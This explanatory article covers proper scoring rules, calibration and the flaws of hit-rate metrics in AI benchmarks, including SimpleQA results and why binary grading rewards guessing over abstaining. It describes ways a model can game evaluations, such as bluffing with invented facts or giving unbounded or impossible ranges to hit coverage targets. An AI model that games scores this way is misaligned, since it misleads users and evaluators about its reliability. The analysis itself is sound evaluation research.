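# Hit-rate metrics and proper scoring rules in AI evaluation

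## What a scoring rule rewards

Many evaluations of AI systems report a hit rate, which is the share of outputs that pass a yes-or-no test, such as whether an answer matches the reference answer or an estimate is close enough to the true number. The cutoff is the line that turns a probability, a distance or a grade into success or failure. A hit rate is simple to compute and explain, but it carries little or no information about how sure the system was of each answer, which people who have to act on the answer often want to know.

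A scoring rule is a formula that gives points to a stated probability once the outcome is known. The idea comes from weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace its spread into economics, where experimenters use scoring rules to draw out people's beliefs, and into public forecasting tournaments such as Good Judgment Open, which uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, which uses the log score.

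The same formulas apply to a language model that attaches a probability to its answers. Confidence is the probability a model states that its own answer is correct. Abstention means declining to answer, such as by saying "I don't know". In the University of Groningen lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) writes that a model should express how likely its prediction is to be correct and signal "I don't know" when it cannot make a correct one. Stated confidence helps a reader only to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated model attaches 70 percent confidence to each of many answers, about 70 percent of them are correct.

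### One answer at 70 percent confidence

Suppose a model is 70 percent sure of its answer to a factual question. This can mean that, among the questions the model cannot distinguish from this one, it gets seven in ten right. The evaluator asks for a confidence between 0 and 1, and the model could report 0.7, 0.5, or 1.0, which would claim certainty. The scoring rule determines which report gets the best average score.

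Write $p$ for the reported probability and $x$ for the outcome, with $x = 1$ if the answer is right and $x = 0$ if it is wrong. The Brier score is the squared difference between the two:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - x)^2$$

Lower is better, and the score runs from 0, for a model that is certain and right, to 1, for a model that is certain and wrong. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what happened:

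$$\text{log score} = \log p \ \text{ if } x = 1, \qquad \log(1 - p) \ \text{ if } x = 0$$

A higher logarithmic score is better. The best possible score is 0, and there is no worst score, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability assigned to the actual outcome approaches zero. Many evaluators flip the sign and call the result log loss, so that lower is better, as with the Brier score.

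If the real chance of a right answer is $q$, the expected Brier score of a report $p$ works out as

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term on the right-hand side does not depend on the report. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when $p = q$. When $q = 0.7$, a model that reports 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21, all of it from the first term. Reporting 0.5 adds 0.04, which raises the expected loss to 0.25, and reporting 1.0 adds 0.09, which raises it to 0.30. Log loss is also lowest in expectation for the honest report, but it penalises misreporting near certainty far more heavily. With natural logarithms, the expected log loss is about 0.61 for a report of 0.7, 0.69 for 0.5 and 1.39 for 0.99. For a report of 1.0 it is infinite, because three times in ten the model will have assigned zero probability to the actual outcome.

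A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every dishonest report has a worse expected score. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper. For scores where higher is better, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write the condition for propriety as $S(Q,Q) \ge S(P,Q)$, where $S(P,Q)$ is the expected score of a forecaster who believes $Q$ and reports $P$. Under strict propriety, the two sides are equal only when $P = Q$. A rule that gives every forecaster one point regardless of the report or outcome is proper but not strictly proper.

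In these definitions, an "honest" forecast reports the forecaster's own probability, even if that probability is wrong. If a model is 70 percent sure of answers that are right only 40 percent of the time, its best report by its own estimate is 0.7. Its average Brier score will then be 0.33, which is worse than the 0.24 it would have received for reporting 0.4. So a strictly proper rule gives the best scores to forecasters who report what they believe and whose beliefs also fit the facts. For a trained system, fitting the facts matters more, and this requirement can be stated without referring to belief. Waghmare and Ziegel include a theorem that a rule is strictly proper exactly when the only forecasts that achieve the best average score over many cases are those that equal the true probabilities, given the information on which the forecasts are based.

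It is easy to write down a sensible-looking rule that fails the test. The linear rule pays the probability that the report gave to the outcome, so $p$ points for a right answer and $1 - p$ for a wrong one. More probability on the truth brings more points, which sounds fair. But the model that is 70 percent sure then expects

$$0.7p + 0.3(1 - p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

and this grows with every increase in $p$. The honest report earns 0.58 and a report of 1.0 earns 0.70. In a 2008 article, Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, show that the same thing happens at every belief except exactly one half: the forecaster always gains by moving the report to 0 or to 1. The linear rule is therefore improper, meaning that some dishonest report beats the honest one, and the dishonesty it pays for is false certainty.

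The same article contains a quick check for any rule of this kind. Let $S_1(p)$ be the loss when the event happens and $S_0(p)$ the loss when it does not. For the honest report to have the lowest expected loss, the slopes of the two functions must satisfy

$$\frac{S_0'(p)}{S_1'(p)} = -\frac{p}{1-p}$$

at every $p$ between 0 and 1. For the Brier score the slopes are $2p$ and $-2(1-p)$, and the ratio comes out right. For log loss they are $1/(1-p)$ and $-1/p$, and it comes out right again. For the linear rule, written as a loss, the slopes are 1 and −1 everywhere. Their ratio is −1, which agrees with the requirement only at $p = 0.5$.

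The table gives expected scores for the model that is 70 percent sure. The last column shows accuracy at a 50 percent cutoff, where a report on the correct side of 0.5 counts as a hit and a report of exactly 0.5 counts as half a hit.

| Reported confidence | Brier score (lower is better) | Log loss (lower is better) | Linear rule (higher is better) | Accuracy at a 50 percent cutoff (higher is better) |
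|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.420 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.540 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.580 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.660 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.696 | 0.70 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.700 | 0.70 |

An evaluator can multiply a proper score by a positive constant, or add an amount that depends only on the outcome, without changing the forecaster's incentives. Dividing the score by that of a reference forecast can make it improper. Weather services often publish a "skill score", which compares the Brier score with that of a forecaster who always states the base rate, the event's long-run frequency. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that the skill score is not proper if the services estimate the base rate from the same sample they are grading, though the problem shrinks as the sample grows. Evaluators also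 have to choose among proper rules, and two such rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders.

### Where the idea came from

Concern about forecasters gaming their grades predates the theory of proper scoring rules. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper from the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950) begins with forecasters who know how their employer will grade them and respond by "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier observes that it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the grade than to predict the weather. Brier wanted a scheme that would influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way" and thought that probability forecasts made one possible.

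Brier's original formula adds up the squared differences over every possible class of weather. With two classes, rain and no rain, it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly double the modern score for yes-or-no events. Brier works through an example of ten forecasts, in which it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19. Someone unable to tell one occasion from another would have done best by stating a 30 percent chance of rain every time, which scores 0.42. Stating 20 percent every time scores 0.44. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with nothing but zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself". By the same arithmetic, predicting no rain with certainty on all ten occasions scores 0.60, although those predictions would have a respectable-looking hit rate of 70 percent.

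The paper also has an early calibration table, covering 85 rain forecasts. Rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, but by much less than it should have. When forecasters gave a chance of 80 percent or more, it rained about half the time. Brier reported that some of the early criticism of the score came from disillusionment at how seldom anyone could predict rain with much certainty. The paper sketches a derivation only for a forecaster who states the same probabilities on every occasion, and it supports its general claim about honest reporting with only that case and the example.

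Gneiting and Raftery trace the log score back at least to *Rational Decisions*, a 1952 paper (reprinted as Good, 1992) that began as a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. In it, Good suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and pointed out a connection with information theory.

Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of propriety to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, the computer scientist who designed the programming language Lisp. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the set-up. A client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he assigned and the weather that followed, and wants a payment rule that makes him state his "actual subjective probabilities". The weatherman can also run experiments at his own expense, and the client wants him to run the ones the client would choose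 if the decision and the costs were the client's own. The solution amounts to selling the weatherman the business and adding a fair side bet on the weather. McCarthy acknowledged that a colleague named Gleason had found an error affecting the case of only two kinds of weather, and that he himself had lost interest by then and never worked out what the problem was.

McCarthy's paper also described what all proper rules have in common when the number of outcomes is finite. Hendrickson and Buehler generalised that description using convex analysis in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971). In the same year, Leonard Savage used scoring rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. The word "proper" seems to come from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy. Gneiting and Raftery gave the theorem its general form in a 2007 paper in the *Journal of the American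 Statistical Association*, which also included a rigorous version of a formula that Savage had called "figurative".

### Proper rules and convex curves

By the theorem, every proper rule comes from a convex function of the probability, and every convex function yields a proper rule. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl or a hanging chain. For a yes-or-no event and a score where higher is better, the convex function is $G(q)$, the expected score of an honest forecaster whose probability for the event is $q$.

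The argument is short. Fix a report $p$. It commits the forecaster to two possible payments, $S(p,1)$ if the event happens and $S(p,0)$ if it does not. If the chance of the event is $q$, the expected payment is

$$q\,S(p,1) + (1-q)\,S(p,0)$$

which is a straight line as $q$ runs from 0 to 1. Each possible report has a line of its own. Propriety says that at every $q$ the line for the honest report is at least as high as all the others. The honest forecaster's curve is then the upper edge of a bundle of straight lines, and such an edge can only bend upwards, so it is convex.

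Conversely, any convex curve $G$ defines a proper scoring rule. For each report $p$, there is a straight line that touches the curve at $p$ and lies on or below it everywhere else. The line's height at $q = 1$ is the score if the event happens, and its height at $q = 0$ is the score if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is $q$ but reports $p$ has an expected score equal to the line's height at $q$. Reporting $q$ honestly gives an expected score equal to the curve's height at $q$, which is never lower, so misreporting never helps. The vertical gap between the curve and the line at $q$ is the expected loss from misreporting. If the curve has no straight stretches, each line touches it at only one point, so every false report lowers the expected score and the rule is strictly proper.

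Negating the Brier score turns it into a reward, and the honest curve is then $G(q) = q^2 - q$. The tangent at $p$ has height $-(1-p)^2$ at $q = 1$ and $-p^2$ at $q = 0$, which are the two Brier rewards. The gap between the curve and the tangent at $q$ is $(p-q)^2$, the same penalty for misreporting as before. For the log score, the honest curve is $q \log q + (1-q)\log(1-q)$, the negative of Shannon entropy, which is the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. In general, negating the honest curve gives a measure of uncertainty that corresponds to the scoring rule. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) relies on this pairing. Its system uses personas simulated by a language model to choose questions for a new user that will reduce uncertainty about the user's other answers, so its predictions should be graded by a rule that matches the measure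 of uncertainty. Entropy corresponds to the log score, and Gini impurity, another measure of uncertainty, corresponds to the Brier score.

Convexity also means that extra knowledge never worsens an honest forecaster's expected score. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly on half the questions in a test and a 90 percent chance on the other half. If it cannot tell the two halves apart, it will report 0.7 throughout. A second model with the same answers can tell them apart and reports 0.5 on one half and 0.9 on the other. Both are perfectly calibrated. The first model's expected Brier score is 0.21, and the second's is 0.17, the average of 0.25 and 0.09 (lower is better). Their expected log losses are about 0.61 and 0.51. Both have a hit rate of 70 percent, but only the second model's reports help a user decide which answers to check. The models differ in what statisticians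 call sharpness, and Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of probabilistic forecasting as maximizing sharpness subject to calibration.

### How hit rates fail

Accuracy at a 50 percent cutoff takes a probability as input, so the theorem applies to it. Gneiting and Raftery list it as the zero-one score and classify it as proper but not strictly proper. If a model honestly reports its probability $q$, its expected score is the larger of $q$ and $1-q$, which graphs as a V made of two straight lines. The model in the example has an expected score of 0.70 for any report above one half, whether 0.51, 0.7 or 1.0, and 0.30 for any report below it. Honest reporting never lowers a model's expected score under this metric, but it never gives the model an advantage over one that rounds every probability to 0 or 1. If training or selection relies on this accuracy alone, nothing in the score keeps the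 report at 0.7, and any other influence, however slight, can move it anywhere on the same side of the cutoff without changing the expected score. The expected score is flat on each side because there is only one cutoff. The Brier score has no flat stretches because it amounts to a weighted combination of tests at every cutoff from 0 to 1.

Hit rates for ranges are worse than accuracy at a 50 percent cutoff, because they penalize honesty rather than merely failing to reward it. An evaluator may ask a model for a range that it is 70 percent sure contains some quantity, such as the population of a town, and count a hit whenever the true figure falls inside. The share of hits is called coverage. Suppose the honest range is 40,000 to 60,000, which has a 70 percent chance of a hit. The model would score higher on average by reporting a range from zero to ten billion, which is sure to contain the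 answer. Counting hits is therefore improper. It rewards ranges far wider than the model's knowledge warrants, whereas the linear rule rewards overstating that knowledge. Gneiting and Raftery propose the interval score, a proper score that penalizes both wide ranges and misses.

Most question-and-answer tests never ask for a probability. The model gives an answer and a grader marks it right or wrong. A correct wild guess earns the same point as a correct, well-founded answer, and adding "I'm fairly sure" doesn't change the score. Because no reported confidence is scored, this marking can't be called proper or improper as a scoring rule for confidence. It does give the model a reason to choose the answer it finds most likely, and to always give an answer. If abstention earns 0, as a wrong answer does, then a model that is 10 percent sure of its best guess expects 0.1 points for stating it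 and nothing for saying "I don't know".

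## Factual questions marked right or wrong

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, contains 4,326 short factual questions. One asks in which years the Mexican general Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. A grading model compares each response with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Developers often report only accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, although the test's designers did not intend it as the headline figure. Accuracy is a hit rate that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either an error or an "I don't know".

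### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, formalizes the incentive to guess. Its Observation 1 shows that under this marking, abstaining never has the best expected score, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

An abstention always earns 0. Any other response $r$ earns 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if not, so its expected score is $q(r)$, the test-taker's own probability that the grader will accept it. No probability is below 0, so no guess has a worse expected score than abstaining. To show that some guess is strictly better, suppose that there are $n$ plausible answers and that the grader accepts at least one of them. Then

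$$\sum_{r} q(r) \;\ge\; \Pr(\text{the grader accepts at least one answer}) = 1$$

If $n$ numbers add up to at least 1, the largest of them is at least $1/n$. The best guess therefore has an expected score of at least $1/n$, which is more than 0.

The accuracy advantage of guessing over abstaining can be tiny. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web page that accompanies the preprint, gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. If it answers "September 10", it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over a thousand such questions, a model that always guesses can expect about 2.7 correct answers and 997 false ones, while a model that always abstains gets none of either. The guesser scores higher because a false answer lowers accuracy no more than an abstention does.

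The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also covers models that can search the web, when the search doesn't settle the question. It requires a grader that gives abstention 0 and accepts some other response. The Bias Benchmark for QA is designed to break that condition. Many of its questions describe two people and ask which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell, and the reference answer is that nobody can know.

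Under right-or-wrong marking, a model loses points for some honest responses, such as abstaining or giving a vague but true answer like "sometime in autumn". But stating doubt, as in "September 10, but I'm mostly guessing", need not change the mark, so a model could guess at every question and still be honest that it is guessing.

### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's page compares two of its small reasoning models, GPT-5-mini (listed there as gpt-5-thinking-mini) and the older o4-mini. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reran both models on SimpleQA in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the preprint. They asked the questions once unchanged and once with an added instruction that only correct answers earn credit and that the model should make its best guess. The last column of the table subtracts one point for each error.

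| Model and condition | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | No answer (%) | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's page | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 |
| o4-mini, OpenAI's page | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 |
| GPT-5-mini, rerun, as asked | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, rerun, as asked | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, rerun, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, rerun, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 | −59.1 |

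On OpenAI's figures, o4-mini wins on accuracy by two points and makes almost three times as many errors. Taking a point off for each error reverses the ranking by a wide margin. A much smaller penalty would do it too. If each error costs $L$ points, the two models tie when

$$22 - 26L = 24 - 75L$$

which gives $L = 2/49$, or about 0.04. To prefer o4-mini on these numbers, a user would have to think that a false answer does less than a twenty-fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. With a full point off, both models score below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would beat them both.

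### The case for plain accuracy

Plain accuracy is useful for comparing models when they must answer every question, as in the last two rows of the table. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8 percent and o4-mini scored 20.2 percent. Kalai and colleagues found this difference statistically significant, as was o4-mini's lead when the models weren't told how they would be scored. So GPT-5-mini could already produce slightly more correct answers, and it had trailed only because it declined questions that o4-mini guessed at.

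There is a good argument for keeping accuracy as the metric and changing the instructions to say that a blank earns nothing. Differences in accuracy would then no longer depend on how willing each model is to guess, and would mostly reflect what the models can recall. Lucky guesses would still raise scores, especially on multiple-choice tests, but every model that guesses would benefit. Guessing also wouldn't be dishonest, because the instructions would ask for it.

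Plain accuracy is also the right score wherever a wrong answer does no more harm than a missing one. Someone who can check a suggestion in seconds loses little by hearing a bad one, and would rather have a model's best guess than a refusal. Any other score needs a number for the harm an error does, which varies with the use. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little damage, with a false figure for the load an elevator can carry.

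Accuracy doesn't measure how well a model separates the questions it is likely to get right from those it isn't, and GPT-5-mini had some ability to do this. When allowed to abstain, it was right on about 43 percent of the questions it answered. When told to guess, it answered a further 62 percent of the test questions but gained only 5.8 points of accuracy, so it was right on roughly 9 percent of the questions it would otherwise have declined. (The split is approximate because a model's answers vary between runs.) Users who ask GPT-5-mini questions in the ordinary way benefit from this ability. Users also rarely say how sure they want a model to be before it answers, as Kalai and colleagues point out, so a test that doesn't tell the model how answers are scored is closer to normal use. Results from such a test should include the error rate alongside the accuracy.

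### How many benchmarks mark this way

To find out how common the problem is, Kalai and colleagues looked at four popular leaderboards in June 2025. Two of them combine existing tests. Stanford's HELM Capabilities uses five and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard uses six, with three in common. The other two each rank models on a test of their own. SWE-bench consists of 2,294 software problems taken from the code-hosting site GitHub, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions from dozens of fields. The survey therefore covers ten benchmarks.

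Nine of the ten benchmarks use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". They include the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of mathematics problems, and SWE-bench, which grades a patch on whether it passes the software's tests.

The partial exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. An honest "I don't know" can get some credit, but probably not much. The grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations (plausible falsehoods). A confident answer with an invented detail could therefore outscore an admission of ignorance. Model graders also sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics, which adds a further reason to bluff.

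Ten benchmarks chosen for their popularity are not a random sample, though developers were reporting scores on many of them. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, listed scores on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. A bigger problem is that some of the nine benchmarks with binary grading hardly test factual knowledge. IFEval checks whether a model can follow instructions such as writing more than 300 words without a comma, which takes little factual knowledge. The survey therefore shows that binary grading is the norm, but not that nine in ten benchmarks reward made-up facts.

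### What leaderboards and model cards report now

Some of this has changed since the survey. In November 2025 the evaluation company Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall whose main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the company then added the test to version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of models, and dropped three older tests, including MMLU-Pro. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) also removed GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, because top models had saturated it, not because of how it was marked.

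Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15 percent of the current index, split between accuracy (10 percent) and a low hallucination rate (5 percent). The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions. This weighting is enough to remove the incentive for blind guessing on this one test. Suppose a model gets half of N questions right and a quarter wrong, abstains on the rest, and then attempts one of the questions it had skipped. A correct answer adds 10/N percentage points to the index through accuracy but subtracts 5/N through the hallucination rate, because the same number of errors is divided by a smaller number of responses that were not fully correct. An incorrect answer subtracts 10/N. The attempt therefore raises the expected score only if the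 answer has more than a two-thirds chance of being correct.

Most of the index has not changed in the same way. Tests that give 1 for a correct first attempt and 0 for anything else still make up 45 percent of it. One of these tests is HLE-Diamond, the refined version of Humanity's Last Exam.

Scores on factual tests have risen fast. When AA-Omniscience appeared, only four of the 40 models tested scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score of 67. The difference means it answers about 12 percent of the questions incorrectly.

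Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. By the same definition, Claude Fable 5.2's rate is about 57 percent, because it failed to answer 21 percent of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 12 percent. The rate is not very informative by itself, because a model can get a low one by declining to answer most questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8 percent. OpenAI reports that the hallucination rate of its GPT-6 Astra fell from 12.2 percent to 4.2 percent, according to The Next Web (2026), but those figures would not be comparable with these if they used a different denominator.

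Anthropic's model cards have changed too. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online rendering of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes factual tests that sort answers into correct, incorrect and uncertain. The key metric is correct answers minus incorrect ones. On 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions, the model was correct on 60.1 percent and uncertain on 12.9 percent, which leaves 27 percent incorrect and a net score of about 33.

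### Whether leaderboards make models guess

Observation 1 proves that accuracy favours guessing, but not that accuracy is why models guess. OpenAI itself says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Part of the cause is pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text.

The usual measure of success in pretraining is log loss on the next word, a strictly proper score. It pushes the model towards probabilities that match the text, and pretrained models tend to be well calibrated in this sense. But a model can match the text well and still generate falsehoods. If the training text never gives a certain person's birthday, the model learns that a date should follow "was born on" but not which one. It spreads its probability over many dates, so whichever it produces is almost certainly wrong. Adding examples of "I don't know"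 to the training text doesn't solve this, because the model can learn how often people say it without learning which questions it should answer that way.

Kalai and colleagues put a lower bound on these errors using the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of items seen only once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, then about a fifth of the birthdays that come up later will be ones the model has never seen, and it should get at least that share wrong. In full, the bound on the error rate is

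$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. The bound holds with at least 99 percent probability. For birthdays and a billion examples, the two middle terms together lower the bound by only about one percentage point. The theorem assumes that facts follow no pattern, which suits birthdays better than most knowledge. The theorem fits the observation that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear many times in the training text. It does not explain why models have so often invented references to books and articles, since the training text also mentions many real books and articles repeatedly.

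Despite this, a finished product need not give false answers. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" never invents anything. Training after pretraining could teach a model to abstain on facts it has not learned, but Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scores are the obstacle. Developers use benchmark results to choose data, algorithms and versions of a model. If most of those results count abstention as failure, a change that makes a model more careful will appear to make it worse. The *Nature* article supports this with an experiment in which a simple consistency check reduced errors in four leading models but also lowered their accuracy.

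That shows a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject a useful change, but not how often developers do so. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, pick versions of one by accuracy and versions of the other by a score that penalizes errors, and then compare how often each guesses in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues did not run this test. Other pressures could also lead models to guess, such as human raters who prefer confident answers, or training that directly rewards only correct answers.

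GPT-5-mini does not fit well with a strong version of the claim. OpenAI released it after o4-mini even though it abstained on about half of SimpleQA and had lower accuracy, so a worse headline score did not prevent the release of a more cautious model. Kalai and colleagues also write that current evaluations leave models "always in exam mode", but in their own rerun GPT-5-mini guessed freely only when instructed to. It declined 63.2 percent of the questions without that instruction and 1.5 percent with it.

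Penalizing errors in an evaluation also does not seem to guarantee that a developer's next model will abstain more. Anthropic reports a net score for Claude Mythos 5.1 on factual questions, which penalizes errors, yet the model abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

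## Numerical answers counted as hits within a tolerance or a range

Some questions ask for a number, such as a price or a death toll, and a model's answer will rarely match the true figure exactly. To report a hit rate, an evaluator must decide how close an answer has to be to count as correct. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that gives an AI agent a forecasting question that has since resolved, a simulated date before the outcome, and only the evidence available by that date. A single number counts as correct if it falls within 10 percent of the true value. A range counts as correct if it contains the true value, and the scoring rules don't limit its width.

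These rules apply to a small part of the benchmark. Of its 345 questions, 40 ask for a quantity, 21 ask when something will happen, and the other 284 are yes-or-no or multiple-choice. For those 284, Chi and colleagues define Brier and log scores as well as accuracy. They also measure how many of an agent's sources were relevant and how many key events behind the outcome it identified. For quantities, accuracy is the only score for the forecast itself. An agent that answered all 40 with an unbounded range would be guaranteed 11.6 percentage points of accuracy on the full set. For comparison, access to a search tool raised average accuracy in the main experiments by about ten points, from 58.7 to 68.8 percent.

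### What a tolerance rewards

Suppose a model has to forecast how many people a factory will employ next year. It assigns a 40 percent probability to the owner cancelling an expansion, which would leave the workforce at exactly 100. It assigns the other 60 percent to the expansion going ahead, spread evenly over every number from 200 to 800. The median of this distribution is 300 and the mean is 340.

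With a tolerance of 10 percent of the true value, a report of $x$ is a hit if the truth lies between $x/1.1$ and $x/0.9$. A report of 300 covers true values from about 273 to 333, which have a probability of only 6 percent. A report of 100 covers only the outcome where the expansion is cancelled, but that outcome has a probability of 40 percent.

| Reported workforce | Chance of a hit | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
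|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.0% | 240 | 114,000 |
| 300 (the median) | 6.1% | 210 | 58,000 |
| 340 (the mean) | 6.9% | 212 | 56,400 |
| 720 | 14.5% | 386 | 200,800 |

Each measure has a different best report. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, gives the general results. Squared error is lowest in expectation for the mean, and absolute error for the median. With a fixed tolerance of $c$ on either side, the best report is

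$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \Pr(x - c \le Y \le x + c)$$

where $Y$ is the unknown quantity. This is the midpoint of the modal interval, the window of width $2c$ that holds the most probability.

A percentage tolerance works the same way on a logarithmic scale, where the window has a constant width. In ordinary units, the window widens as the reported number grows, which favours high numbers. If the expansion were certain, the mean and the median would both be 500, but reporting 720 would give the best chance of a hit.

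100 is the right answer for a model asked for the number most likely to fall within 10 percent of the truth, so reporting it isn't necessarily dishonest. But a manager who takes it as a typical outcome will be badly misled, because there is a 60 percent chance that the workforce will be at least twice as large. Gneiting argues that evaluators should either tell forecasters the scoring formula in advance or ask for a particular summary, such as the mean, and use a score for which that summary is the best answer. A tolerance penalizes a model that honestly reports its mean or median, and it gives models no reason to say how uncertain they are.

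Ordinary error measures need the same care because they can rank the same forecasters differently. In a simulation with 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price, Gneiting compared a statistician who knew the process generating the prices with a pessimist who always forecast 0.05. The statistician reported the true mean each day and had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. The pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the price was usually far below its mean. The statistician could have cut the absolute error to 0.86 by reporting the median instead.

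### How a model can game coverage

An endless range always contains the truth, as Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) note in *QuantSightBench*, so evaluators often set a target instead of counting hits. They ask for ranges that the model is 90 percent sure of, and check whether about 90 percent of them contain the truth. This check is useful if the model reports its ranges honestly, but it is easy to game. For every ten questions, a model can give nine endless ranges and one that can't contain the answer, such as a workforce between −2 and −1. Exactly 90 percent of its ranges will then contain the truth, but none will give the user any information.

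On a finite test, this strategy even looks better calibrated than honest forecasting. An honest forecaster with perfectly calibrated 90 percent ranges will hit the target on average, but on 100 independent questions its coverage will typically be about three percentage points too high or too low. The chance that its coverage is exactly 90 percent is only about 13 percent. If the evaluator ranks models by their distance from the target, the model with the useless ranges will usually rank above the honest one.

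A limit on width would rule out infinitely wide ranges, but it would bring back the problem with tolerances. If ranges can be at most 60 wide, a model gets the most hits by placing a 60-wide range wherever it captures the most probability. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) shows that counting hits at a fixed width is essentially the only score that rewards this choice of range. It also notes that such a range describes a forecast's location, while a range with a set probability also describes its spread.

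### The interval score

The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler introduced in 1972, charges for both width and misses. For a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the true value $y$ with probability $1 - \alpha$, it is

$$(u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\, l - y) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\, y - u)$$

Lower scores are better. For a 90 percent range, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so the score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the range misses the true answer. *A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals* (Garrabrant, 2018) recommends this version for calibration training.

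To see why the score rewards honesty, consider raising the upper end of a range by a small amount $d$. The width always increases by $d$. If the truth lies above the range, the miss also shrinks by $d$, which saves $2d/\alpha$. The expected change in the score is therefore

$$d - \frac{2d}{\alpha}\Pr(Y > u)$$

This is negative, and so an improvement, as long as the chance that the truth lies above $u$ is more than $\alpha/2$. Beyond that point, widening the range makes the expected score worse. The same argument applies to the lower end. The best 90 percent range therefore leaves a 5 percent chance on each side under the model's own probabilities. No other report has a better expected score, so the interval score is proper for this kind of range.

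The next table applies the 90 percent version to the factory forecast.

| Reported range | Chance that it contains the truth | Expected interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 100 | 40% | 4,800 |
| 200 to 800 | 60% | 1,400 |
| 100 to 700 | 90% | 700 |
| 100 to 750 | 95% | 675 |
| 100 to 800 | 100% | 700 |
| 0 to 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 |

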